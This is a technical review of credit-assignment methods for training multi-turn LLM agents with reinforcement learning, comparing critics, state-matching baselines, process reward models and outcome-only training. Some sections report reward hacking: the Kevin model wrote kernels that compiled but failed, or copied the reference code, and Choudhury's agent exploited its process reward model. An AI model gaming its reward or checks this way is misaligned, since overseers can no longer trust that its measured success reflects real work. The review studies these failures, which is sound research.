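When a model writes a single answer and is rewarded only at the end, the change in value across a step is that step's advantage. This no longer holds for an agent, because the same action can get different replies from its environment.

Suppose an agent always runs a particular search at a given step. The search works 80% of the time and otherwise times out. The agent's chance of success is 70% after a working search and 20% after a timeout, so the value before the search is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Even with a perfect critic, the one-step estimate of the search's advantage is +0.1 when it works and −0.4 when it times out. The true advantage is 0, because the agent always searches at that step. The estimates are right on average, but each one depends on whether the search happened to work.

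The final reward can be random too. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied. The results varied mostly because the tests called external services or were sensitive to rounding errors.

### Restarting from the middle

The cleanest way to average out luck is to return to the same point and continue from it many times, as VinePPO does with text. For an agent, returning to an earlier point also means restoring files, running programs and perhaps a login on a website. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) calls an environment "non-serializable" if software can't readily save and restore its intermediate states. One of its examples is SWE-agent, the design that Golubev and colleagues followed. Rerunning all the earlier commands can recreate a state, but this takes longer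 with every turn and works only if each command does exactly what it did before.

For work inside a sandbox, restoring an earlier state is now largely an engineering problem. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the file system and the text the agent had seen after every turn. Each save stores only what changed during the turn, so saving every turn of a long episode is practical. It doesn't save the computer's memory, and it allows branching only from turns where the files and text are enough to continue. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return a sandbox to an earlier state within milliseconds, or make many copies of it for parallel training.

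For agents that use graphical programs, saving the files isn't enough to restore an earlier state. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser, but closes network connections when it restores them. It compares what the agent sees before and after restoring, but cautions that a match doesn't prove that the two states are identical or will develop in the same way. Restoring a sandbox also can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email.

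### What a restored state can show, and what a log can't

Zhang sets out when restarts reveal a turn's contribution. Restore the same state twice, take action a in one copy and an alternative a′ in the other, and let both episodes finish under the same model, rules and scoring. Averaged over many repeats, the difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of

Δ = E[ R after a − R after a′ | same state ]

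Δ is the advantage of a in that state if a′ is a fresh response from the current model and the same model finishes both episodes. It is not the advantage if a′ is a different alternative, such as doing nothing.

With only a few repeats, the estimate is as noisy as VinePPO's. The restored state also has to include everything that affects what follows. A text record is sometimes enough. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that rerunning a team of agents from its written record is exact, apart from sampling error, if the record contains every relevant tool result, memory and decision. If the record omits something relevant, exactness is no longer guaranteed.

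Zhang's second result shows how badly an incomplete log can mislead. Let Z be a hidden fair coin toss, equal to 1 or 0. The recorded history is always the same, the agent's action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1. The log then shows action 1 in half the episodes, action 0 in the other half, and success in all of them, and two different worlds could have produced it.

| Hidden Z | Action and reward in the log | Other action's reward in world A | Other action's reward in world B |
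|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 1, reward 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Action 0, reward 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds only half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 adds 0.5 to the average reward. In world B the roles are reversed, and the same choice subtracts 0.5. The two worlds' logs are identical, so no method that uses only the recorded text, actions and rewards can determine whether action 1 helps or hurts, no matter how many episodes are recorded.

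The example depends on an unrecorded link between Z and the action. If the agent had chosen at random, independently of Z, a quarter of its episodes would have failed. All the failures would follow action 0 in world A and action 1 in world B, so the data would distinguish the two worlds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model samples its actions based only on the text it sees, so hidden state doesn't bias the policy gradient. The practical difficulty is that the same long history almost never occurs twice. The second result applies more directly to logs of people's work, where the person may have known something the log omits, and to records that leave out part of what the agent saw.

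### Different kinds of action, and few ways to check them

Every step in a mathematical solution is a piece of reasoning, but an agent's turn might form a plan, query a database, ask the user a question, recover from an error or tidy up a file. Some of these actions can't be undone. Zhang argues that a few turns, such as the choice of a debugging strategy, account for much of the difference between success and failure, but that they can often be identified only afterwards. An update that averages over tokens, as in Golubev and colleagues' version of DAPO, also gives a long, routine plan more influence than a short, decisive command.

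Zhang thinks that PRMs built for mathematics can't simply be applied to agents, because a reader can check a line of algebra on the page, but the quality of a search query depends on what it returns and what the agent does with the results.

Some environments, though, provide true rewards along the way. Golubev and colleagues suggest rewarding a coding agent for passing some of the tests or reducing the number of compiler errors, but they didn't try this. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The model gets several attempts and sees the test results and running time after each one. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0.

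These scores come from running the kernel, so they don't depend on a learned model, but they can still reward the wrong thing. When Baronio and colleagues also gave credit for code that merely compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled but didn't work. It also learned to copy the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, until the researchers added rules against this.

### Discounting returns

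Training on single answers normally uses a discount factor γ of 1. The reasons to discount are stronger for agents, particularly when each turn has its own score. Suppose the model's first kernel is wrong, its second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and its third runs at 1.5 times the standard speed.

| | First kernel | Second kernel | Third kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (γ = 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
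| Return with γ = 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.8 |
| Return with γ = 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

With γ = 0, the first attempt gets no credit for leading to the later ones. With γ = 1, it gets as much credit as the second kernel and more than the best one, because Baronio and colleagues compare returns across all turns, and earlier turns have more later scores counted in their returns. A γ of 0.4 gives the first attempt some credit without ranking it above the best kernel. They compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and also compared summing the scores with using the best later score. Summing with γ = 0.4 worked best over eight turns.

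A discount factor of γ = 0.4 suits short episodes with a score at every turn. A reward ten turns away keeps only 0.01% of its weight, so a single reward at the end of a 100-turn task would have almost no effect on the early turns. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a reward 100 turns away keeps 37%.

Discounting a final reward also favours shorter episodes. With γ = 0.99, an extra turn is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 1% of its current level, for example from 80% to 80.8%. This can be reasonable, since each turn takes time and money, but it may discourage checks that seldom find a problem. Golubev and colleagues instead applied no penalty up to a threshold number of turns, then increased it steadily to 1 at the maximum number.

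### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, gave the name "echo trap" to a failure in which an agent repeats the same reasoning and its training then collapses. They used four tasks:

- Bandit is a single choice between two options. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled back, so mistakes may be permanent.
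- Frozen Lake is a walk across slippery ice, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- WebShop is a simulated shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Bandit, Sokoban and Frozen Lake and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, with at most five turns per episode. On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, although PPO collapsed later. On Frozen Lake, PPO was less stable than GRPO, possibly because the random moves made values hard to predict. Both algorithms did well on WebShop.

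With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same starting position fell sharply around step 40, an early warning of the collapse in average reward around step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the gradient usually marked the point after which training did not recover. Repetitive text was another warning sign. Early in Bandit training, the model offered various guesses about what the options' names, Dragon and Phoenix, implied, but by step 150 it only announced in nearly identical words that it would pick Dragon. Dragon is the better option, paying 0.25 on average, so some of this repetition would be expected from a model that had learned such a simple task.

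The most effective remedy was to train only on the starting positions where rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, dropping the least varied quarter of positions delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping the least varied half prevented it. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model and letting the probabilities of successful actions rise further before clipping also helped.

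Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning fades because sparse, delayed rewards can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. In one Sokoban episode, the agent talked about pushing the target, which is impossible, but solved the puzzle and received the reward.

Missing turn rewards may well contribute to the collapse, but the experiments don't show that they were the only cause. Training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn. Sokoban already had a small penalty for every action and a bonus for each box on a target. GRPO spread the total of these rewards over the whole episode, but training also collapsed with PPO, whose critic allows different advantages at different points. The remedies worked without adding any turn rewards.

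Training may also have included the environment's tokens, since the paper's stated objective covers every token in the episode. In a separate test on Sokoban, masking those tokens improved performance, and so did a version of GAE that accounts for turns. The GAE result is some evidence that finer credit assignment helps.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proposes another cause for a related failure, in which the reasoning still varies but hardly depends on the problem. The researchers argue that when all attempts at a problem earn similar rewards, the reward has little influence on the update. The terms that keep the model varied and close to its original version stay just as strong, so they dominate the update. When the researchers trained separate models on problems with high, medium and low reward variation, performance was steadily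 worse at lower variation. Training mainly on the high-variation problems raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average peak success rate with PPO from 67.6% to 74.5% on four tasks, one of them single-turn. Turn rewards could help under this explanation too, because they would often make rewards differ between attempts.

Golubev and colleagues found another possible source of repetition. Developers often discard episodes that exceed the model's length limit, but in many of these the agent is stuck in a loop. Training then never penalises looping, which can make it more common. Golubev and colleagues kept these episodes and gave rewards only at the end of each episode, based on a test result and a turn penalty. Their agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 20.5% to 39.0%.

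## How can credit be given to single turns?

To credit a single turn, an algorithm has to estimate how well the episode was going before and after the turn. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods published up to July 2026 whose main purpose is credit assignment, and 31 of them deal at least partly with agents. The methods differ mostly in the source of the estimate, which can be a trained critic, other episodes that passed through the same situation, a program or model that judges the turn, or information that the agent doesn't have.

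Many of the results come from the benchmarks WebShop, the simulated shop described earlier, and ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent moves around a house and does chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

### Critics that value whole turns

Training of this kind largely starts with *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024). Earlier methods had also treated a whole response as one action, but they used the critic only to pick among the responses of a frozen language model. ArCHer trains the language model too, in three steps:

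1. The agent acts in the environment. The algorithm stores every turn, with the history before it, its reward and the history after it.
2. The critic learns Q, the value of a response, and V, the value of a history. The target for Q is the turn's reward plus the discounted V of the next history. The target for V is the average Q of the responses that the current model would write.
3. The current model writes new responses to stored histories, and every token in a response gets Q − V as its weight.

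The last step needs no interaction with the environment, because the critic supplies the score. The critic can also keep learning from old episodes, which PPO discards.

In most experiments, the agent was GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. One task was Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to find one of 157 words and loses a point for each turn. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The paper's claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency is based on this comparison. But −17 is close to the worst possible score of −20, and much of the gain may come from reusing old episodes rather than from crediting whole turns.

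The paper also gives a theoretical reason to prefer turn-level critics. If responses have up to L tokens, the worst-case bound on the error in the advantages is γ√L times larger for a token-level critic than for a turn-level one. With 64 tokens and γ = 0.95, it is 7.6 times larger.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) implements the idea as a small change to ordinary PPO. The critic predicts one value just before each response, GAE runs over turns instead of tokens, and all tokens in a response share the turn's advantage. With this change, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well, whereas both had to stay at 1 in the token-level version, where an episode can have thousands of time steps. The table shows the average rewards.

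| Task and model | GRPO | PPO over tokens | PPO over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 3 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion, long reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, 7 billion | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The researchers tried to stop GRPO from collapsing on WebShop by dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, and using more varied problems. None of these changes worked.

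PPO over turns is slightly better than PPO over tokens on WebShop and clearly better on Sokoban. That gain may not come from the critic alone, because Turn-PPO also clips differently. It multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response and clips the product. If each token in a 300-token response becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 1.35, above the limit of 1.2. Clipping therefore excludes whole turns from the update much more often, which Li and colleagues believe makes training more stable.

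Turn-PPO can't distinguish between the tokens in a response. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens, and combine the resulting advantages:

A = A(turn) + α [ A(token) − average A(token) in the response ]

Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.4, and its three tokens have token-level advantages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with α = 1 the final weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. These still average 0.4, because the turn's advantage sets the overall credit for the response and the token advantages only divide it among the tokens.

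With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining both levels gave higher average success on ALFWorld and WebShop than using either level alone. With 7 billion parameters, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. A critic with only the first two of the language model's 28 layers did better than a full-sized one. It also cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, which weakens one of the main objections to critics, that they add too much computing time.

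The evidence has gaps, however. The error bars for these benchmarks come from running the same trained model three times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues also varied α between benchmarks, from 0.25 to 3.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Instead of using a critic, one can compare the actions taken in the same situation across different episodes. Agents often return to the same web page or room, especially early in training, when they tend to move in loops. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeats in an algorithm called GiGPO.

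GiGPO samples a group of episodes of the same task, as GRPO does, and then searches them for identical environment states. Each turn's advantage has two levels:

A = A(episode) + ω A(step)

The episode advantage is the episode's total reward minus the group's average. The step advantage is the discounted return from that turn onwards minus the average discounted return of all turns taken from the same state. Both can be divided by a standard deviation. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1.

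Suppose GiGPO samples eight episodes of one shopping task. Four of them reach the same page of search results, and two of those end with the right purchase. The other four search for the wrong thing and fail. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the four turns on the results page get these advantages, before any division:

| Action on the results page | What follows | Return | Episode | Step | Total |
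|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right product | Buys it two turns later | 0.90 | +0.75 | +0.49 | +1.24 |
| Opens a wrong product | Searches again, buys the right one six turns later | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.33 | +1.08 |
| Goes to the next page | Fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| Opens another wrong product | Buys it and fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.66 |

The step advantage penalizes these two failures more heavily. Half of the episodes that reached this page succeeded, compared with a quarter of all eight, so a failure from here falls further below the average. The detour gets less credit than the direct route only because of discounting. With γ = 1, both successful actions would have a step advantage of +0.5.

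If all eight episodes had passed through the page exactly once, and there were no discounting, the step advantages would repeat the episode advantages. GiGPO therefore adds information mainly at states that only some episodes reach, or that one episode visits several times. It also ignores what happened earlier in an episode, although two agents on the same page may have read different product descriptions on the way there and so have different chances of success.

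Two other teams have rerun the comparison with GRPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their papers are *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The table shows success rates.

| Study | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
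| Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Fang and colleagues | 70.3% | 85.2% | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | 66.3% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 66.1% |

Feng and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained about 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 to 9 on WebShop. Removing either level of the advantage lowered success substantially. The gain is therefore well supported on these two benchmarks. The extra calculations took about 0.54 seconds of a 363-second training round, or 0.15%. (The paper gives under 0.002%, apparently because the fraction was not converted to a percentage.)

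GiGPO also beat PPO, by 86.7% to 54.4% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, but this comparison is less informative. According to Chen and colleagues, that version of PPO copies the final reward to the end of every response and runs GAE within each response separately, so its critic never passes credit from one turn to another.

The gain can be much smaller outside these benchmarks. Dai and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter database agents scored about 2 points higher with GiGPO than with GRPO, and only 0.2 points higher than with DAPO, which gives every turn the same advantage.

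### When states rarely repeat

A turn whose state occurs only once has no other turn to compare it with, so its step advantage is 0. If no states repeat, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. This was a minor problem in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the states in a group occurred only once. It could be much worse on a live website, where a changing advertisement or a clock makes every page slightly different.

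One remedy is to treat sufficiently similar states as identical, but a loose threshold then gives a barely related state as much influence as a nearly identical one. Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, avoids a threshold. It measures the overlap in wording between states, with more weight on rare words, and gives each return in the baseline a weight proportional to

e^(similarity / 0.1)

where identical states have a similarity of 1. A state with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5.

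This helps when a state has close neighbours, but not when it is unusual. The formula as printed includes the episode's own return, and a state's similarity to itself is 1. If the states in the seven other episodes all have a similarity of 0.5, the episode's own return makes up about 95% of the baseline, so the step advantage again shrinks almost to 0. States with similar wording can also differ in an important way, such as two pages that differ only in the words "out of stock".

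ProxMO succeeded on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.1% of WebShop tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.2% and 62.3% for GiGPO in the same study. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it led by 5.0 and 1.7 points. Training took about 1% longer than with GRPO. But ProxMO was designed for states that don't repeat, so ALFWorld, where most states do, is a poor test of it.

ProxMO also strengthens the advantage of successes on hard tasks and weakens that of failures on easy ones. With the paper's settings, this adjustment changes the episode advantage by at most 2.3%, and by less than 1% if the success rate is between 25% and 75%. The paper reports that removing the adjustment lowered success in every category of ALFWorld task. Because the adjustment is so small, differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for the drop.

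### Turn rewards from automatic checks

In some environments, a program can check each turn and reward it without comparing episodes. Wei and colleagues gave their two-turn search agent a separate reward for the search turn, which led to steadier training and success in 100% of tool calls. Ding and colleagues similarly penalize formatting errors in single turns.

Dai and colleagues give their database agents a more detailed reward. A query that fails to run or repeats an earlier one earns 0. Any other query earns 1 plus the share of the correct answer's cells that appear in its result. For example, a query that returns 500 cells, including eight of the correct answer's ten, earns 1.8.

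Dai and colleagues deliberately don't penalize the 492 surplus cells, because a sensible search often starts broad and then narrows. But a query that returns the entire table could therefore earn the full 2 points while revealing little about which cells matter. The reward for the final answer has to counteract this. For every turn except the last, they average two advantages, one from the final reward and one from the checks. The last turn uses only the final reward.

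The method beat GRPO by 3.25 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 with a 30-billion-parameter model. Step rewards may matter less for stronger models, although these three models also differ in design and prior training. The check requires the correct result of the final query, so it works only in training on problems with known answers.

### Asking another model about every turn

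When no program can check a turn, another model can judge it. Fan and colleagues use Jev 1.13, a general-purpose "decision model" that outputs probabilities for the answers to yes-or-no questions. After each episode, it receives the task and a log of all actions and observations, and estimates the probability that each turn made progress towards completing the task. They didn't train it on step labels or adapt it to the benchmarks.

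If p is the probability of a "yes", the turn's extra credit is

c = (p − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all turns in the group of episodes. The algorithm multiplies c by a weight and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. Suppose the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A turn with p = 0.9 then gets +2. With a weight of 1, that more than offsets an episode advantage of −1, so a good turn in a failed episode can become more likely.

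The credit is also available when every episode in a group fails, which happened in 9 of the 16 groups in the first round of training on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

On WebShop, the agent would have learned from this formula to avoid buying. Untrained agents often choose the wrong product, so purchases got low scores on average, while searches and returns to the search page got high ones. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training by comparing the average scores of different kinds of action. For WebShop they therefore subtracted the average for the same kind of action, so that each purchase was compared only with other purchases.

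| Method, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with turn scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with turn scores | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

With the turn scores, GRPO reached 80% success on ALFWorld after 70 rounds, while GiGPO took 120. The exception was tasks that involve two objects, where GRPO with turn scores succeeded 66.7% of the time and GiGPO 81.1%. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run.

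The title's claim that credit assignment "has been addressed" goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from one small model and two benchmarks. The decision model also brings in outside knowledge. GiGPO learns only from the outcomes of its own episodes, but the decision model may already have learned about household tasks and online shopping, and Fan and colleagues don't know what data it was trained on. The question it is given in ALFWorld also lists what counts as progress, such as a useful new move, and what doesn't, such as returning to a searched place without a reason. Part of the gain may therefore come from this added knowledge instead of from better credit assignment.

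Each turn also gets credit only for its own score, regardless of what happens in later turns. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, this is not potential-based shaping, so it can change which behaviour the training ends up favouring.

### Two reward models called AgentPRM

A process reward model for agents can learn from the agent's own episodes instead of outside knowledge. Two unrelated papers from 2025 both use the name AgentPRM for such a model.

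*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trains a PRM to predict Q, the expected return after a given action. The current agent plays each task many times, and the target for an action is the average return of all episodes that took the same action after the same history. The agent then writes pairs of responses to the same history, and online direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the response that the PRM scores higher more likely relative to the other. This avoids rewarding trivial steps for a high Q-value, because the Q-values of two responses to the same history differ only by their advantages.

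Choudhury started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on example episodes and repeated this cycle three times, with 10,000 new episodes each time. Success on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. The last gain was three tasks. When the agent wrote 16 responses at every turn and used the PRM to choose one, it reached 91.0%. GPT-4o succeeded on 65.7% with the same prompt and no further training.

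Within a single cycle, the agent eventually learned to exploit the PRM. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall from 82% and ended at 70%, while the PRM's score on validation data kept rising. The same kind of reward hacking occurs with PRMs for math. Choudhury tried to detect it by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge. The scores all rose together, so only the real success rate revealed the problem. Training a new PRM on the latest agent's episodes let the agent improve again, which is a good reason to repeat the cycle.

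The other work, *AgentPRM* by Xi and colleagues (2025), trains a PRM to capture two properties of a step. "Promise" is the probability that the step leads to the goal, which is close to Choudhury's Q. "Progress" describes how successive steps depend on each other. The PRM outperformed other scoring methods across several tasks, models and sampling strategies, and it kept its lead as the agent used more computation per task. These results mainly concern choosing among sampled actions, and the paper's conclusion presents better training as a potential use.

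### Critics that know the answer

Training problems often come with a solution that a critic can use but the agent can't see. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used such a critic to train agents that work with a person over several turns. In one task, the agent writes a Python function from a vague description and can exchange up to ten messages with a user simulated by another language model to find out the details. Ten hidden tests then check whether the function is correct.

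The critic reads the reference code as well as the conversation. It is a language model that scores tokens as implicit process rewards do, by the log-ratio between its own probabilities and those of a frozen copy from before training. A response's score is the average over its tokens. To train the critic, the researchers take pairs of recorded episodes of the same task and minimise

−log σ( β × sum of scores in the better episode − β × sum of scores in the worse one )

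where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The agent then writes 16 candidate responses for each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer responses from the top half to those from the bottom half.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
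| SWEET-RL with an ordinary numerical output for the critic | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

GPT-4o, without training on the task, also scored 40.4%. On a web design task, SWEET-RL beat GPT-4o 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.8% for DPO on whole episodes. With a 70-billion-parameter model, SWEET-RL led by 3.8 points in programming.

SWEET-RL's advantage depended on giving its turn-level critic the reference code. Without the code, it did worse than DPO on whole episodes, so finer credit didn't help when the critic couldn't judge the turns well enough. The critic also needs enough data, and with 3,000 training episodes SWEET-RL still trailed DPO.

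Giving the critic information hidden from the agent makes advantages more precise, but it can also make a lucky guess look like a good decision. In the earlier library example, the agent's average success rate was 72.5%, and checking the version first raised it to 95%. Suppose the agent checks by asking the user. With a critic that is given the answer, a right guess has an advantage of +0.275, a wrong guess −0.725 and asking +0.225. Over many tasks, guessing averages −0.225, so these advantages are correct on average.

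A ranking doesn't record that a wrong guess does far more harm than a right guess does good. Suppose the 16 candidates are eight questions, four right guesses and four wrong ones. The top half contains the right guesses and four of the questions, and the bottom half contains the other four questions and the wrong guesses. Questions are equally common in both halves, so the training gives no net push towards asking. SWEET-RL's results show that the method works despite this, but using the size of the advantages might teach agents to ask more often.

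### Credit from probabilities and from citations

Turn scores can also come from comparing the probabilities that different models assign to an agent's actions, which requires no reference solutions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does this with iStar, which extends PRIME's implicit rewards to whole actions. The PRM trains on pairs of better and worse episodes with a DPO objective, much like SWEET-RL's critic but without hidden information. GRPO or another algorithm then uses the PRM's step scores to train the agent. Training alternates between the PRM and the agent, so the PRM stays current with the agent's behaviour.

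The training objectives of iStar and SWEET-RL depend only on the total score of each episode, so a single pair of episodes can't show which turn was decisive. The model has to learn this from similar turns in many episodes, which may be difficult when decisive turns are rare.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using what the agent writes instead of its probabilities. Long research tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the agent regularly replaces its history with a summary. Self-Credit has the agent cite the turns that provided critical evidence, and uses those citations as a first guess at which turns mattered.

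A model could game this by citing every turn, so the algorithm checks the citations against other episodes on the same question. It matches two searches if they found largely the same documents, and then multiplies the episode's GRPO advantage by a weight for each cited turn:

- In a successful episode, a cited turn normally gets a weight above 1. The weight is higher still if at least two successful episodes and no failed ones cite a matching turn.
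- If both successful and failed episodes cite it, the extra weight disappears, because the turn evidently doesn't decide the outcome.
- In a failed episode, a cited turn can get a larger penalty if at least two failed episodes and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

All other turns keep a weight of 1. Because the weights are never negative, Self-Credit can change how strongly a turn counts but not whether it counts for or against the agent. GiGPO and the decision-model scores can change both. Under Self-Credit, a useful search in a failed episode still becomes less likely.

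Yin and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 37.0 points over its untrained version and beat the best other training method by 8.5 points. With 32 billion parameters, the lead was 5.6 points. The untrained models worked without summaries, so part of the 37-point gain may come from handling long histories better. The test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. On two other research benchmarks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the leads were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

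### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ArCHer, Turn-PPO, VETTA | A trained critic | Wrong values lead to wrong credit |
| GiGPO | States that repeat across episodes | No turn credit where states don't repeat |
| ProxMO | States with similar wording | Similar wording can hide important differences |
| Automatic checks | A program that can check a turn, sometimes with the right answer | Rewards only what the program measures |
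| Decision-model scores | A capable outside judge and a well-chosen question | Can change the goal of training |
| Choudhury's AgentPRM | A trained PRM and many new episodes to update it | The agent learns to exploit the PRM |
| SWEET-RL | A trained critic and reference solutions | Ranking can favour lucky guesses |
| iStar | A trained PRM and pairs of better and worse episodes | Learns turn scores only from episode totals |
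| Self-Credit | Useful citations and turns that match across episodes | Can't reward a good turn in a failed episode |

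## Does training with per-step signals beat training on outcomes alone?

Training with per-step signals beats training on outcomes alone in most published comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. But nearly all of them use small models, and many don't fully match compute across methods. Developers have also trained strong reasoning models and agents on outcomes alone.

### The case for outcomes alone

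DeepSeek's researchers tried a PRM while developing DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned it. Their January 2025 report on the model gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labelling by hand doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the training.

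They found the PRM useful for ranking answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They published no figures from this experiment. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out, the report places the failed attempt in the early stages of the project, so the result doesn't show how the better PRMs that came later would perform.

These reasons also apply only to judging steps. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for whole answers too when it trained R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, and used simple rules to check accuracy and format instead. None of this counts against methods such as VinePPO, which assign credit for a checked outcome to smaller parts of an answer without judging any step.

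Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, objected to the idea of assigning credit step by step. It trained Kimi k1.5, also released in January 2025, without a PRM or a critic. An exact critic gives a mistaken step a negative advantage, so the model learns to avoid it. Moonshot's researchers wanted the model to explore such steps, because it can learn trial and error from a solution that goes wrong and then recovers. Rewarding only the correct final answer makes the mistake, the correction and the answer all more likely.

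This argument is weaker than it looks, because an exact critic also gives the correction a large positive advantage. The model therefore still learns to correct mistakes, though it makes fewer of them to learn from.

Outcome rewards have worked for agents too. Golubev and colleagues nearly doubled their coding agent's success rate with a test result and a turn penalty at the end of each episode. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu trained the agents of its earlier GLM-4.5 model with outcome supervision and repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from text it wrote. These examples show that outcome rewards can be enough, but not that turn rewards would have been worse, since Golubev and colleagues never tried them.

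### What the laboratories do now

DeepSeek still uses GRPO, which has no critic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company first trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with its own prompts and rewards. Rewards come from a program when it can check the result. For other tasks, the model itself judges episodes against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The description mentions no step rewards. A later stage gives feedback on every token, but that feedback comes from the specialist models.

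Zhipu developed asynchronous algorithms for GLM-5 that let the model learn continuously from long interactions. Asynchronous training alone does not make credit assignment more fine-grained. Alibaba has published less about its recent Qwen models. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, still listed the Qwen3.5 technical report as forthcoming.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, does use step rewards. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) explains that one outcome can depend on thousands of actions, and calls it "mathematically precarious" to assign credit within 200,000 tokens of text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the details. Each turn's reward has three parts:

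r = α r(process) + β r(speed) + r(performance)

The process part of the reward penalizes malformed tool calls and mixed languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed part is higher when the agent finishes sooner than a reference time, which encourages the agent to run tools in parallel. The performance part measures task success. A turn's advantage is its return-to-go minus a baseline B that is constant across the episode.

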